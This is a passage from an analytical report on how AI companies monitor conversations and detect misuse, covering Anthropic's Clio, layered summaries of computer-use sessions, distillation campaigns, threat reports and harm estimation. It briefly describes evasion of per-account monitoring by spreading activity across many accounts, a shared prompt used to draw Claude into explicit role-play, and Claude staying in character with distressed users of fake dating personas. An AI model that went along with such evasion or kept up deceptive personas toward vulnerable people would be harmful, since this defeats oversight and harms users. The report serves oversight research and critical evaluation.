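The two companies' results agree most closely on who is most at risk. In the Claude study, disempowerment potential was more common among more vulnerable users. In the ChatGPT trial, people who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations.

The trial is stronger evidence than the Claude study because participants reported their loneliness before it began. In the Claude study, one model read each conversation and rated both the user's vulnerability and the potential for harm, so one rating may have influenced the other. Neither study shows that chatbots made vulnerable people worse.

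Companies could compare their results better by using the same classifier prompts. OpenAI published the prompts for its emotional classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues published theirs so that other providers could use them. If OpenAI ran Anthropic's prompts on ChatGPT conversations, the categories would match, though the models applying the labels might still differ.

Outside researchers can avoid relying on providers by asking users for their records. The September 2026 study *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers. A program removed names and contact details on each volunteer's device before upload. The researchers can check a model's labels against the text they hold. They can also see how one person's use changes, since the histories cover several years.

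Such long histories can still identify people, so the researchers plan to share only part of the data, and only with academics who agree not to identify anyone. Volunteers may also differ from other users. People who have confided in ChatGPT about a crisis may be among the least willing to donate their history, so a low rate of distress among donors wouldn't show that distress is rare among all users.

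## Searching for misuse across accounts

When Anthropic runs Clio to enforce its rules, it leaves out the aggregation thresholds and the privacy auditor so that it can trace the results to accounts.

### What changes in a safety run

In these safety runs, authorised staff can open example conversations from a cluster, using a feature that Tamkin and colleagues call "traces".

In a safety run, the models presumably still follow their instructions to leave out names and contact details, but this does little for anonymity when the results link to accounts. The phrase "privacy-preserving" in the Clio paper's title therefore describes research runs, whereas users' privacy in a safety run depends mainly on how few people have access and how few conversations they read.

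Safety runs can also bring new people under review. A classifier flags a conversation for its content, whereas Clio can lead a reviewer to an account because its conversations resemble those of other accounts, even if none of them breaks a rule.

Anthropic justifies this use of Clio by saying that safety runs are consistent with its terms and contracts, that strict access controls apply, and that clustering can reveal harms its other safeguards weren't designed to catch. It also argues that similar clustering tools were already widely available, and that disclosing Clio was better than running it in secret. Clio may also spare some users from wrongful enforcement, because it shows where classifiers flag harmless conversations.

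These are reasonable arguments for having such a system, but the terms show only that Anthropic is allowed to do this, not that users expect it. The company's limits can also change. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed among the protections against misuse of Clio that it did no analysis by geography, but Anthropic's election study of October 2026 covered only US conversations.

### Three networks found with Clio

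The 2024 paper describes three cases in which a suspicious cluster led to an investigation and then to bans.

The search-spam network used the free version of Claude.ai. Each request on its own was ordinary marketing work, but the accounts all asked about the same topic in similarly worded prompts.

In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Here each conversation did break the rules on its own, but Anthropic generally doesn't ban an account for one violation of this kind. It removed these accounts because they were acting together, which it could see only by comparing them.

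The third group was reselling access to Claude without permission. A reseller's customers may ask for normal things, so their conversations may not reveal the resale. Clio showed heavy traffic from several accounts that suggested violations, and the investigation established that they were reselling access. Tamkin and colleagues give few details, so it's unclear how much the discovery depended on comparing accounts and how much on the volume of traffic.

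Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it caught several attempts at misuse that a search for matching text would have missed. These cases show that the method can find networks of accounts, but not how often it does, because Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many accounts they banned or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent.

Innocent people can also look coordinated. If a lecturer tells 200 students to ask Claude for keywords for the same imaginary shop, their conversations could form a cluster much like the spammers'. Even when a cluster is mostly misuse, some of its conversations may not belong there. At Clio's measured error rate of about 3%, banning every account in a cluster of 1,000 accounts with one conversation each could wrongly ban about 30. These risks are a good reason for Anthropic's policy of not acting automatically on clusters alone.

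### Watching a launch and an election

Anthropic also runs Clio when it expects unfamiliar risks. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could control a computer desktop. The company had tested the feature but accepted that it couldn't anticipate every failure. After the launch, it used Claude to find conversations in which the model controlled a desktop, then ran Clio on a large sample of them. The Trust and Safety team used the results to adjust its safeguards and act against some accounts.

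Before the US elections that November, the search deliberately included conversations related to politics "even if only loosely". Many of the resulting clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Others led to further Clio runs, limited reading by staff and, in some cases, bans.

Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. The company's rules prohibited this, but much of it would be ordinary work for a campaign volunteer, so the number of removals does not measure how often people tried to deceive voters.

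Tamkin and colleagues present both periods as searches for "unknown unknowns", but they don't name any unforeseen type of harm that the searches found.

### Checking the safety classifiers

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation in a random sample of 500,000 a concern score from 1 to 5. A friendly chat about favourite books would score 1, and an explicit threat of violence would score 5.

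The researchers then calculated each cluster's average score and the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation between the two was 0.71, so differences in one account for about half of the variation in the other. This doesn't show how often the model and the classifiers agreed about individual conversations. If the classifiers flagged half of a cluster and the model gave high scores only to the other half, they would still seem to agree about the cluster.

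The most useful clusters were those where the number of flags didn't match the concern score. Many flags with a low score suggested false alarms, while few flags with a high score suggested missed misuse.

| Type of conversation | Likely error | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on CVs and job applications | False alarms | Personal details may have looked like an attempt to track someone |
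| Programming questions related to security or networking | False alarms | Classifiers sometimes took them for hacking attempts |
| Combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons | False alarms | Classifiers often flagged descriptions of weapons and damage |
| Choosing profile pictures | False alarms | Classifiers flagged an innocuous cluster too often |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Misses | Classifiers often failed to flag them |
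| "Uncensored" novels with extreme sex and violence | Misses | Classifiers flagged 60% |
| "Unconstrained" role-play with sensitive themes | Misses | Classifiers flagged 31% |

These results gave Anthropic specific things to fix. A miss doesn't mean Claude complied with the request, because Claude may have refused or another safeguard may have stopped it.

But the comparison treats the model's scores as correct. To justify this, the researchers had people rate 200 conversations on the same scale and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with the model's scores. That is strong agreement about which conversations are more worrying, but the scores themselves could still be wrong, since a model that rated every conversation one point too high would rank them just as well. Ranking a random sample would probably also be harder, because the safety tools had flagged half of the 200, which therefore included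 far more obviously harmful conversations than ordinary traffic does.

If the model and the classifiers both miss the same type of harm, the clusters containing it get few flags and low scores, so nothing prompts a closer look. The search-spam conversations would probably have passed both checks.

The score and the classifiers may also measure different things. The scale gives potential self-harm as an example of a 4, but a person who tells Claude about thoughts of self-harm may not be breaking any rule. A classifier designed to find rule-breaking could correctly leave these conversations unflagged, and a cluster of them could then look like a classifier failure.

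For the same reasons, the 60% figure for novels does not measure the classifiers' sensitivity. Some conversations in that cluster may have been within the rules, in which case the classifiers correctly did not flag them.

### Layered summaries of long sessions

When Claude operates a computer, one action may reveal very little. A user who has Claude click a button could be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built for this problem.

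The system starts with a single interaction, meaning everything the model received and the reply it produced. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. A model summarises it in a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted and what happened in the real world.

A model then reads hundreds of these short summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report describes the types of use, assesses possible harms, assigns a harm level and cites interactions that support its conclusions. If a reviewer agrees that the report suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the others. The random sample helps because the cited interactions alone might be one-sided.

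Sumers and colleagues had staff compare summaries of single interactions with the originals. The staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The researchers also measured errors in the harm levels assigned to users but didn't publish the results. Reviewers read the model's report before deciding whether to look further, so they might never discover harm that the report left out.

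Anthropic applies the same access rules to these summaries as to the original text, and only its Safeguards team uses the system. Privacy therefore does not depend on a model removing every private detail. The system is better suited than Clio to finding repeated misuse by one person, while Clio is better at finding similar behaviour among many people.

The instructions list possible harms, but the model must also flag anything else that is clearly harmful. As a result, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't specifically cover. Apart from known testers' activity, the worst behaviour the company had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

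### Linked accounts in distillation campaigns

Anthropic's largest published example of a search across accounts concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude without permission.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
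|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |

Together, the campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 670 exchanges each. Someone who sends 20 messages every working day would reach that total in less than seven weeks, so many of the accounts may not have stood out by volume alone.

The content could look normal too. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt is unremarkable on its own but stands out when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

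Anthropic's detection tools look for such patterns in the requests and for signs of coordination between accounts. In the DeepSeek case, these signs included shared payment methods and matching timing. Investigators then used network addresses and other technical records to work out who was responsible, sometimes with help from other companies that had seen the same activity.

Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, which shows how much an enforcement search can reveal about the people behind an account. Outsiders would need the same technical records to check the accusations. Anthropic argues that copied models are dangerous because they may lack safeguards, but it also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its work.

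Independent research supports comparing accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested monitors on campaigns spread over many accounts. Monitors that analysed all accounts together detected these campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%, while those that checked each account separately detected almost none.

If the 2% also refers to weeks, a provider would get about one false alarm a year. If only one week a year contained a real campaign, about half of the provider's alarms would be false. The monitor detects a coordinated change of topic, which can have innocent causes. For example, a company that tests a model from ten accounts can look just like one that is copying it. Innocent coordination also doubled between two periods of the same log, so a provider would have to keep checking what is normal for its users.

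In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the data taken by distillers by around 90% to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this figure refers to the amount of Claude's written reasoning that distillers extracted, not the number of campaigns Anthropic detects. Anthropic can't directly count what undetected campaigns took, so the true reduction could be smaller.

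The defences combine classifiers, account bans and limits on access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, according to the Chinese-language news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Anthropic now charges for requests blocked by safeguards this accurate, so some customers will pay for requests blocked by mistake.

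### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has described its enforcement methods in less technical detail. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. The company also acts on reports from users and outsiders. Staff may review flagged content, and users can appeal decisions. The document gives no error rates for these methods.

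According to *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI's reviewers consider a flagged message alongside the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. If they decide on a ban, the company may also close the person's other accounts.

OpenAI also looks for misuse that its automated tools haven't flagged. In a 2024 disclosure, the company said its human investigators search particular services for specific harms, such as fraud, and then act against the accounts involved. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* quotes OpenAI as focusing on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". Anthropic uses Clio for a similar reason.

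Both companies ban whole networks, including the scam operations in Southeast Asia and Nigeria that OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes. Leads can come from outside a company's usage records. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public information as sources alongside the company's own detection tools, so a ban alone doesn't show that those tools found the network.

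## What threat reports contain and how cases are chosen

Providers ban far more accounts than they describe in public. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published that September, covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes 44 cases. One case can involve thousands of accounts, but providers are still highly selective about which bans they write up.

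### From a signal to a published case

A case begins with a sign that something is wrong. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in the September report through its own detection and investigations, and the other two through tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI warned Anthropic about banned users who had returned to ChatGPT, which led it to a network in Kenya.

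A blocked request can also start an investigation. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers stopped Claude from helping with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic looked further because the work was meant for a military institute, and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

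Investigators then look for related accounts and outside evidence, and the case may grow. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed think tank in Israel, whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work.

Next they try to establish who is responsible. Users sometimes reveal this themselves. The staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location from Anthropic, then repeatedly named their employers in conversation with Claude. Other cases are less certain. Anthropic has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind one influence operation, but low confidence that a man or team tracking Uyghurs in Syria worked as a contractor for Chinese state security. Stolen login keys can also point to the wrong person. One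 French-speaking hacker spent a month using keys taken from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to be the customers' own.

The provider bans the accounts and may pass what it knows to governments, other AI companies or the platforms where the material appeared. A ban doesn't always end the operation. The people behind the virus-research platform regained access to Claude within days.

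Finally, the provider decides what to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but are the most notable and novel it has found. It doesn't say how many other operations it investigated. In the biology cases, it also withheld the names of countries, institutions and most of the biological agents, partly because the people involved were working scientists who may have meant no harm.

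Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some could have helped with weapons. The report's five biology case studies don't show that proportion.

### Anthropic's September 2026 report

The table counts each named group, developer or case study as one case.

| Area of harm | Cases |
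|---|---|
| Surveillance | 10 |
| Influence operations | 9 |
| Distillation | 7 |
| Hacking | 6 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 |
| Biological misuse | 5 |
| Scams and fraud | 1 |

These numbers don't show how common each type of misuse is. The report has six weapons cases and one fraud case, but fraudsters almost certainly outnumber people designing missiles. A routine scam is unlikely to qualify as novel.

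The fraud case was unusually large. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play fictional people on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio also paid real people to make video calls to make the apps seem genuine. When some users told a persona about a serious illness or acute distress, Claude stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

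In Mali, a single subscriber used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic believes he was an independent consultant. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number without a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, which ended his access to Claude's engineering help. The system runs other models on local computers, so the ban did not shut it down.

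In a third case, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and supported different political sides depending on who was paying. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little attention from real readers.

The figures in these cases measure activity, and the harm is harder to establish. The 25,000 people talked to a fake persona, but the report doesn't say how many lost money or how much they lost. Anthropic acknowledges that it often can't follow an operation after the material leaves Claude.

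Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. In Category One, content stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. Anthropic put the Kenyan network in Category One, three operations in Category Two, and three in Category Three. It put the operation in the Central African Republic in Category Four because a radio station broadcast the operation's material daily. It did not rate four accounts that supplied Russian state media.

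The scale measures how far content spread, not whether anyone believed it. A rating can be too low if the provider lacks evidence. Anthropic put the UAE operation in Category Three because it couldn't confirm that the operation had drawn broad public attention or affected policy, although the operators wrote testimony for delivery at the UN Human Rights Council.

For hacking, Anthropic tries to judge "uplift", meaning how much more harm an attacker did with AI than they would have done without it. Nobody can observe the same attacker carrying out the same campaign without Claude, so the judgement depends on what investigators think the attacker could have done alone.

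### How the other companies' reports compare

OpenAI has reported on misuse for longer than Anthropic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) contained ten cases, four of them probably Chinese in origin. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) had three entries on scams, four on covert influence and one on "virtual targeting".

More recent reports cover only one or two operations each. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation and discusses the impact of each. The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under invented journalists' names. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for.

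OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the highest rating it has given any operation it has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published work seemed to be the employees' own research. The rating therefore describes the reach of the whole operation, and ChatGPT may have contributed little to that reach. Operators who report to a superior also have a reason to exaggerate their success, so their claims need outside confirmation.

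Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on a wider range of evidence: activity on Gemini, the group's own research, and the work of Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that investigates break-ins. Investigators who examine a hacked company's computers can see damage that never appears in a chatbot's records, but they may not be able to tell whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

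The May report describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a software flaw that the maker hasn't fixed and usually doesn't know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that finding it early "may have prevented" this. The caution is appropriate because Google can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

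Microsoft comes closest to publishing a trend. In July 2025, it identified more than 200 pieces of AI-generated content from hostile states, over four times the number in July 2024 and over ten times the number in July 2023, according to California Insider's *Microsoft*. One busy campaign could have produced most of the 200, so the number of campaigns may have grown much less. Microsoft (2026) bases its latest annual security report on signals from billions of users and millions of organisations. These signals give a far broader view of attacks in general than of how people misuse any particular model.

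Expert Insights' *Microsoft Warns AI Is Accelerating Phishing, Malware, and Identity Fraud* (2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers found most misuse involves generating text, code or media, for tasks such as drafting phishing emails, translating and summarising stolen data. These uses are less dramatic than most of Anthropic's September cases, and probably closer to what a random sample of misuse would contain.

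Readers could mistake several of the published figures for totals. In a separate study of attackers' methods, for instance, Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on hacking.

| Figure | What it counts | Why it isn't a total |
|---|---|---|
| 44 cases, December 2025 to August 2026 | Cases in Anthropic's September report | Anthropic chose the most notable |
| 832 accounts, March 2025 to March 2026 | Accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse | It leaves out anyone the company didn't catch, and one person can have many accounts |
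| About 35 research efforts in 30 days | Research on Claude linked to certain state institutions | Most of it was harmless, and other users were outside the search |
| More than 200 items, July 2025 | AI-generated content that Microsoft traced to hostile states | It covers only what Microsoft identified |

Cases also vary in size, from one account to thousands. The operation in the Central African Republic involved one Claude account, while a man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news used 29. Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, used 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period.

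### What a case proves, and why more cases may not mean more misuse

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of misuse happens. The Mali case, for example, is strong evidence that a lone consultant used a chatbot to build a surveillance system for a whole country. A regulator might have doubted that this was possible before September 2026.

Cases also help others recognise similar activity. A man in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for quotes. Each task looked like ordinary office work, but together they suggested that he was evading export controls for Russian defence customers. Another provider that knows about this case can look for the same combination. Anthropic may also spot propaganda while its authors are still preparing it, whereas a social media company usually sees it only after publication.

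The number of cases in a threat report doesn't show how common misuse is or whether it is rising. Suppose there are 100 operations in one year, and a provider catches and reports 20% of them. The next year there are 80, but better tools allow it to catch and report 40%. The number of reported cases would rise from 20 to 32, even though misuse fell by a fifth.

DeepSeek's use of Claude is an example of this difficulty. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. In September, it attributed over 12.1 million to the company in just 14 days of July, about 80 times as many. The increase is so large that some of it probably reflects real growth. But the September report also describes DeepSeek secretly passing its own customers' requests to Claude, which would be a growth in misuse if DeepSeek had only recently started doing it, but an improvement in detection if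 Anthropic had only recently noticed it.

A change in what a provider publishes can also create a false trend. The number of cases in OpenAI's reports fell from ten in June 2025 to two in October 2026, but by then OpenAI was also publishing separate accounts of single operations. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes one from August, about a scam centre in Cambodia.

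New categories are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's threat reports had no section on conventional weapons until September 2026. The new section may mean that weapons designers had started using Claude, or that Anthropic had started looking for them. The company had also built new classifiers for weapons design, which should detect more of it even if the amount stays the same.

### Estimating the cases that nobody found

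Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If few do, the lake must hold many fish they haven't caught.

The same method could work for misuse if two groups searched independently. Suppose a provider finds 40 operations that used its model, outside researchers find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The outsiders found 12 of the provider's 40, or 30%. If they found the same share of all operations, their 30 must be 30% of the total:

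estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two groups found 58 different operations between them, out of an estimated 100, so about 42 remain unseen. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone means the true total could be anywhere from roughly 75 to 145.

The most important assumption is that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. This assumption often fails in practice, because both groups find careless operators more easily than careful ones. Suppose there are really 300 operations, 50 careless and 250 careful.

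| | Careless operations | Careful operations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Found by the provider | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Found by outsiders | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Expected on both lists | 12 | 0.4 | About 12 |

The lists look the same as before, and the formula still gives about 100. It misses 200 operations because the overlap between the lists comes almost entirely from the careless group. The outsiders found 40% of careless operations but only 4% of careful ones, so their 30% success rate on the provider's list is a poor guide to their success rate on other operations.

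Tips from the outsiders cause the same error, because the provider didn't find those operations independently. If four of the 12 shared operations came from tips, removing them leaves 36 operations on the provider's list and an overlap of eight, which raises the estimate to 36 × 30 / 8, or 135. At least two of the nine influence operations Anthropic reported would need this correction, because they began with tips.

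Using only published cases could lower the estimate further. If both groups publish their most striking cases, the same operations will tend to appear in both sets of reports. A fair estimate requires each group's full list, including the dull cases.

Other errors push the estimate up. Companies use different names for the same attackers, so matches may go unnoticed. Anthropic's GTG-20006, for example, appears to be the Russian group that others call Midnight Blizzard. If four of the 12 matches went unnoticed, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150. It would also be too high if the outsiders' list included operations that never used the provider's model, which may be hard for outsiders to tell.

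The estimate also cannot cover operations that the provider could not detect, such as those run entirely on a private copy of an open-weight model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that a single operation may use several companies' models. Providers could therefore compare their lists, but they would have to leave out cases they had learned about by sharing information.

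### Disputes about credibility

The most heated argument so far has been about Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a highly sophisticated hacking campaign, and called this a fundamental shift.

Many security specialists were unconvinced. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports complaints that Anthropic had played down the human role and told professionals little they didn't know. Some researchers suspected marketing, since calling a model dangerously capable also advertises its abilities. Others objected that the report contained too little technical evidence for outsiders to check its claims.

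Part of the disagreement is about what counts as autonomous. TechRadar accepts that AI probably did 80% to 90% of the work. But a person who does only a tenth of the work may still make every important decision, such as choosing the target and deciding what to steal. Anthropic's September 2026 report is clearer about this, saying that people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them.

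Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* defends the 2025 report, arguing that security teams that dismiss such disclosures as hype will be less prepared for real attacks. Forrester adds that the public would not have this evidence if the provider hadn't released it. Because the evidence comes only from the provider, threat reports are worth reading but hard to verify.

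Anthropic says it publishes threat reports because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services, and because it hopes other developers will recognise the same patterns. The September report also includes more details that outsiders can check. For many cases it lists web domains, network addresses or social media accounts, so a company can search its own records for signs of the same attackers.

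Other investigators have confirmed parts of several cases. All Eyes on Wagner independently identified the people behind the operation in the Central African Republic. Microsoft had already described one of the methods that GTG-20006 used to steal data from hotel guests. After OpenAI exposed the supposed Israeli think tank, researchers named as its affiliates denied any connection to it, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These findings are good evidence that the operations existed, but they can't confirm how much the attackers relied on Claude or ChatGPT.

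It is harder to tell whether the report is marketing. Anthropic admits to some embarrassing failures, including one that a pure advertisement would probably leave out, in which Claude helped Chinese security officials across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. But Anthropic also stresses in the report that attackers made almost no use of its newest and best-protected models. In the biology section, it concludes that safety requires keeping some customer data, a policy that many of its business customers had opposed.

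OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably from China, that posted comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI needs such data centres, so it benefits if people associate this complaint with foreign propaganda. However, OpenAI calls the underlying debate legitimate, and its description of the accounts may well be accurate.

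Journalists then select again from the reported cases. In *Anthropic report*, written for Axios, Basu (2026) picked five of the September cases as among the most alarming, including the missile builders in Yemen and the surveillance system in Mali. The five did not include the dating apps, which reached at least 25,000 people.

An independent auditor could check what the models did by reading the conversations behind a few cases. The auditor would need to choose those cases at random from the provider's full list of investigations, because the provider could otherwise offer only the ones with the best evidence.

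## Whether usage totals can support a claim about population-level risk

Population-level risk is about harm to people, and most of that harm happens after the conversation ends. To get from a usage total to a claim about harm, an analyst has to estimate several things that the records don't contain, even if an audit confirms that the provider's cases are real and its counts are right.

### From labelled conversations to harm

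Suppose a provider's classifier finds conversations in which people with chest pain ask whether they should go to hospital. Four steps lead from those labels to a statement about harm:

1. Count the conversations and correct for the classifier's errors.
2. Convert conversations into people, since one worried person may ask five times.
3. Estimate how many of those people came to harm, for example by staying at home during a heart attack.
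4. Subtract the number who would have come to harm anyway, after searching the web, asking a relative or ignoring the pain.

As a formula:

excess harm = people exposed × (risk with the model − risk without it)

Usage data can at best show how many people were exposed, which here means that they asked the chatbot. The two risks depend on what people did after the chat and what they would have done without it.

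Suppose a million people ask this question in a year and 2% of them delay treatment they need. The table shows how the result depends on what would have happened without the chatbot.

| Share who would have delayed anyway | Delays with the chatbot | Delays without it | Excess harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 more delays |
| 2% | 20,000 | 20,000 | None |
| 3% | 20,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 fewer delays |

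The provider's records would be identical in all three cases. The headline "20,000 people delayed treatment after asking a chatbot" would also be true in all three, including the one where the chatbot did a lot of good.

The overall result can be zero even when the chatbot harms a minority of users. Suppose it lowers the risk of delay by half a percentage point for 900,000 people, but raises it by 4.5 points for 100,000 who describe their symptoms badly. It prevents 4,500 delays in the larger group and causes 4,500 in the smaller one. An analyst would need to apply the formula to each group separately to detect the harm.

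*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) shows how easily a claim about risk can leave out what happens after a chatbot replies. In this physician-led test of four chatbots that are now outdated, between 5% and 13% of replies were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Because so many people ask chatbots about their health, the study suggests that millions of patients could be receiving unsafe advice. That inference is reasonable, but the test couldn't show how many patients would follow the advice, how many would come to harm, or whether they would have found better advice elsewhere.

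With misuse, the people exposed are often not the users. A provider may be able to count a scammer's conversations but usually can't count the people who received the scammer's messages. When Anthropic estimates a hacker's "uplift", it is trying to do the formula's subtraction for a single attacker.

### Without which model?

"Risk without the model" could mean the risk in a world with no chatbots, or in one where the same people use a rival's chatbot. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for covering both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk they add given that other developers exist.

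Marginal risk alone can be misleading. Suppose five companies' chatbots together cause 10,000 extra delays a year, compared with having no chatbots. If any one company closed its chatbot, its users would switch to an equally risky rival, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. A regulator deciding whether to restrict one company would need to know the marginal risk, but a regulator writing rules for all five should consider all 10,000 delays.

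### An estimate built from a usage rate

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate a harm using public data in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They point out that a raw count of AI incidents combines how readily people report incidents, how much people use AI, and how often that use causes harm. They therefore estimate exposure and harm separately for two periods and compare the trends.

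The main example concerns people in the US who turn to chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them.

One analysis took OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to its own estimates of how many Americans use any of the main chatbots. It then used OpenAI's figures to estimate the share of ChatGPT's replies that fell short, which was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

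| Estimate for the US | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesired reply | 60% | 33% |

Undesired replies became less common per conversation but more numerous overall, a pattern Mengesha and colleagues call "Mitigating". After roughly allowing for uncertainty in each estimate, they give this pattern a probability of only 59%. They put the chance that exposure and harm per conversation were both growing at 10%, and the chance that the trends were too weak to classify at 32%.

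The trend is more believable than the totals. OpenAI measured the share of undesired replies in conversations it called challenging, and that share may have been much lower in ordinary ones. If the true shares were a tenth as high in both years, the totals would fall to 240,000 and 400,000, but the trend would be the same.

Mengesha and colleagues applied the same 0.15% to both years, so the tripling in estimated exposure comes entirely from growth in the number of chatbot users. The estimate would not capture any increase in people's willingness to discuss suicide with a chatbot.

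"Harm" in this example also means a bad reply, and nobody knows how many people hurt themselves because of one. The researchers searched a news-report database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. After removing duplicates and general articles, they found one case from 2024 and three from 2025. News reports probably miss most cases, but most bad replies may not lead to injury, so the true number could be almost anywhere from 3 to 4,000,000.

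A second source, the AI Incident Database, produced a far higher count of harm for 2025, between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of it came from two entries, one of which was based on a usage statistic from OpenAI's own statement about users with signs of suicidal thoughts.

Mengesha and colleagues accept that a full analysis must also subtract any harm that AI prevents. If a chatbot persuades someone to call a crisis line, that conversation counts towards the 12 million, but the estimate leaves out the benefit.

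### What Clio's designers say it can't show

Tamkin and colleagues divide Clio's limitations into those that better models might reduce and those that come from its basic design. Several of these limitations directly affect the formula.

Clio can't determine what a user intends. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for an email about an unpaid bill. The user could be running a scam, or could feel awkward about asking an associate for money. Both might type the same words, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't help.

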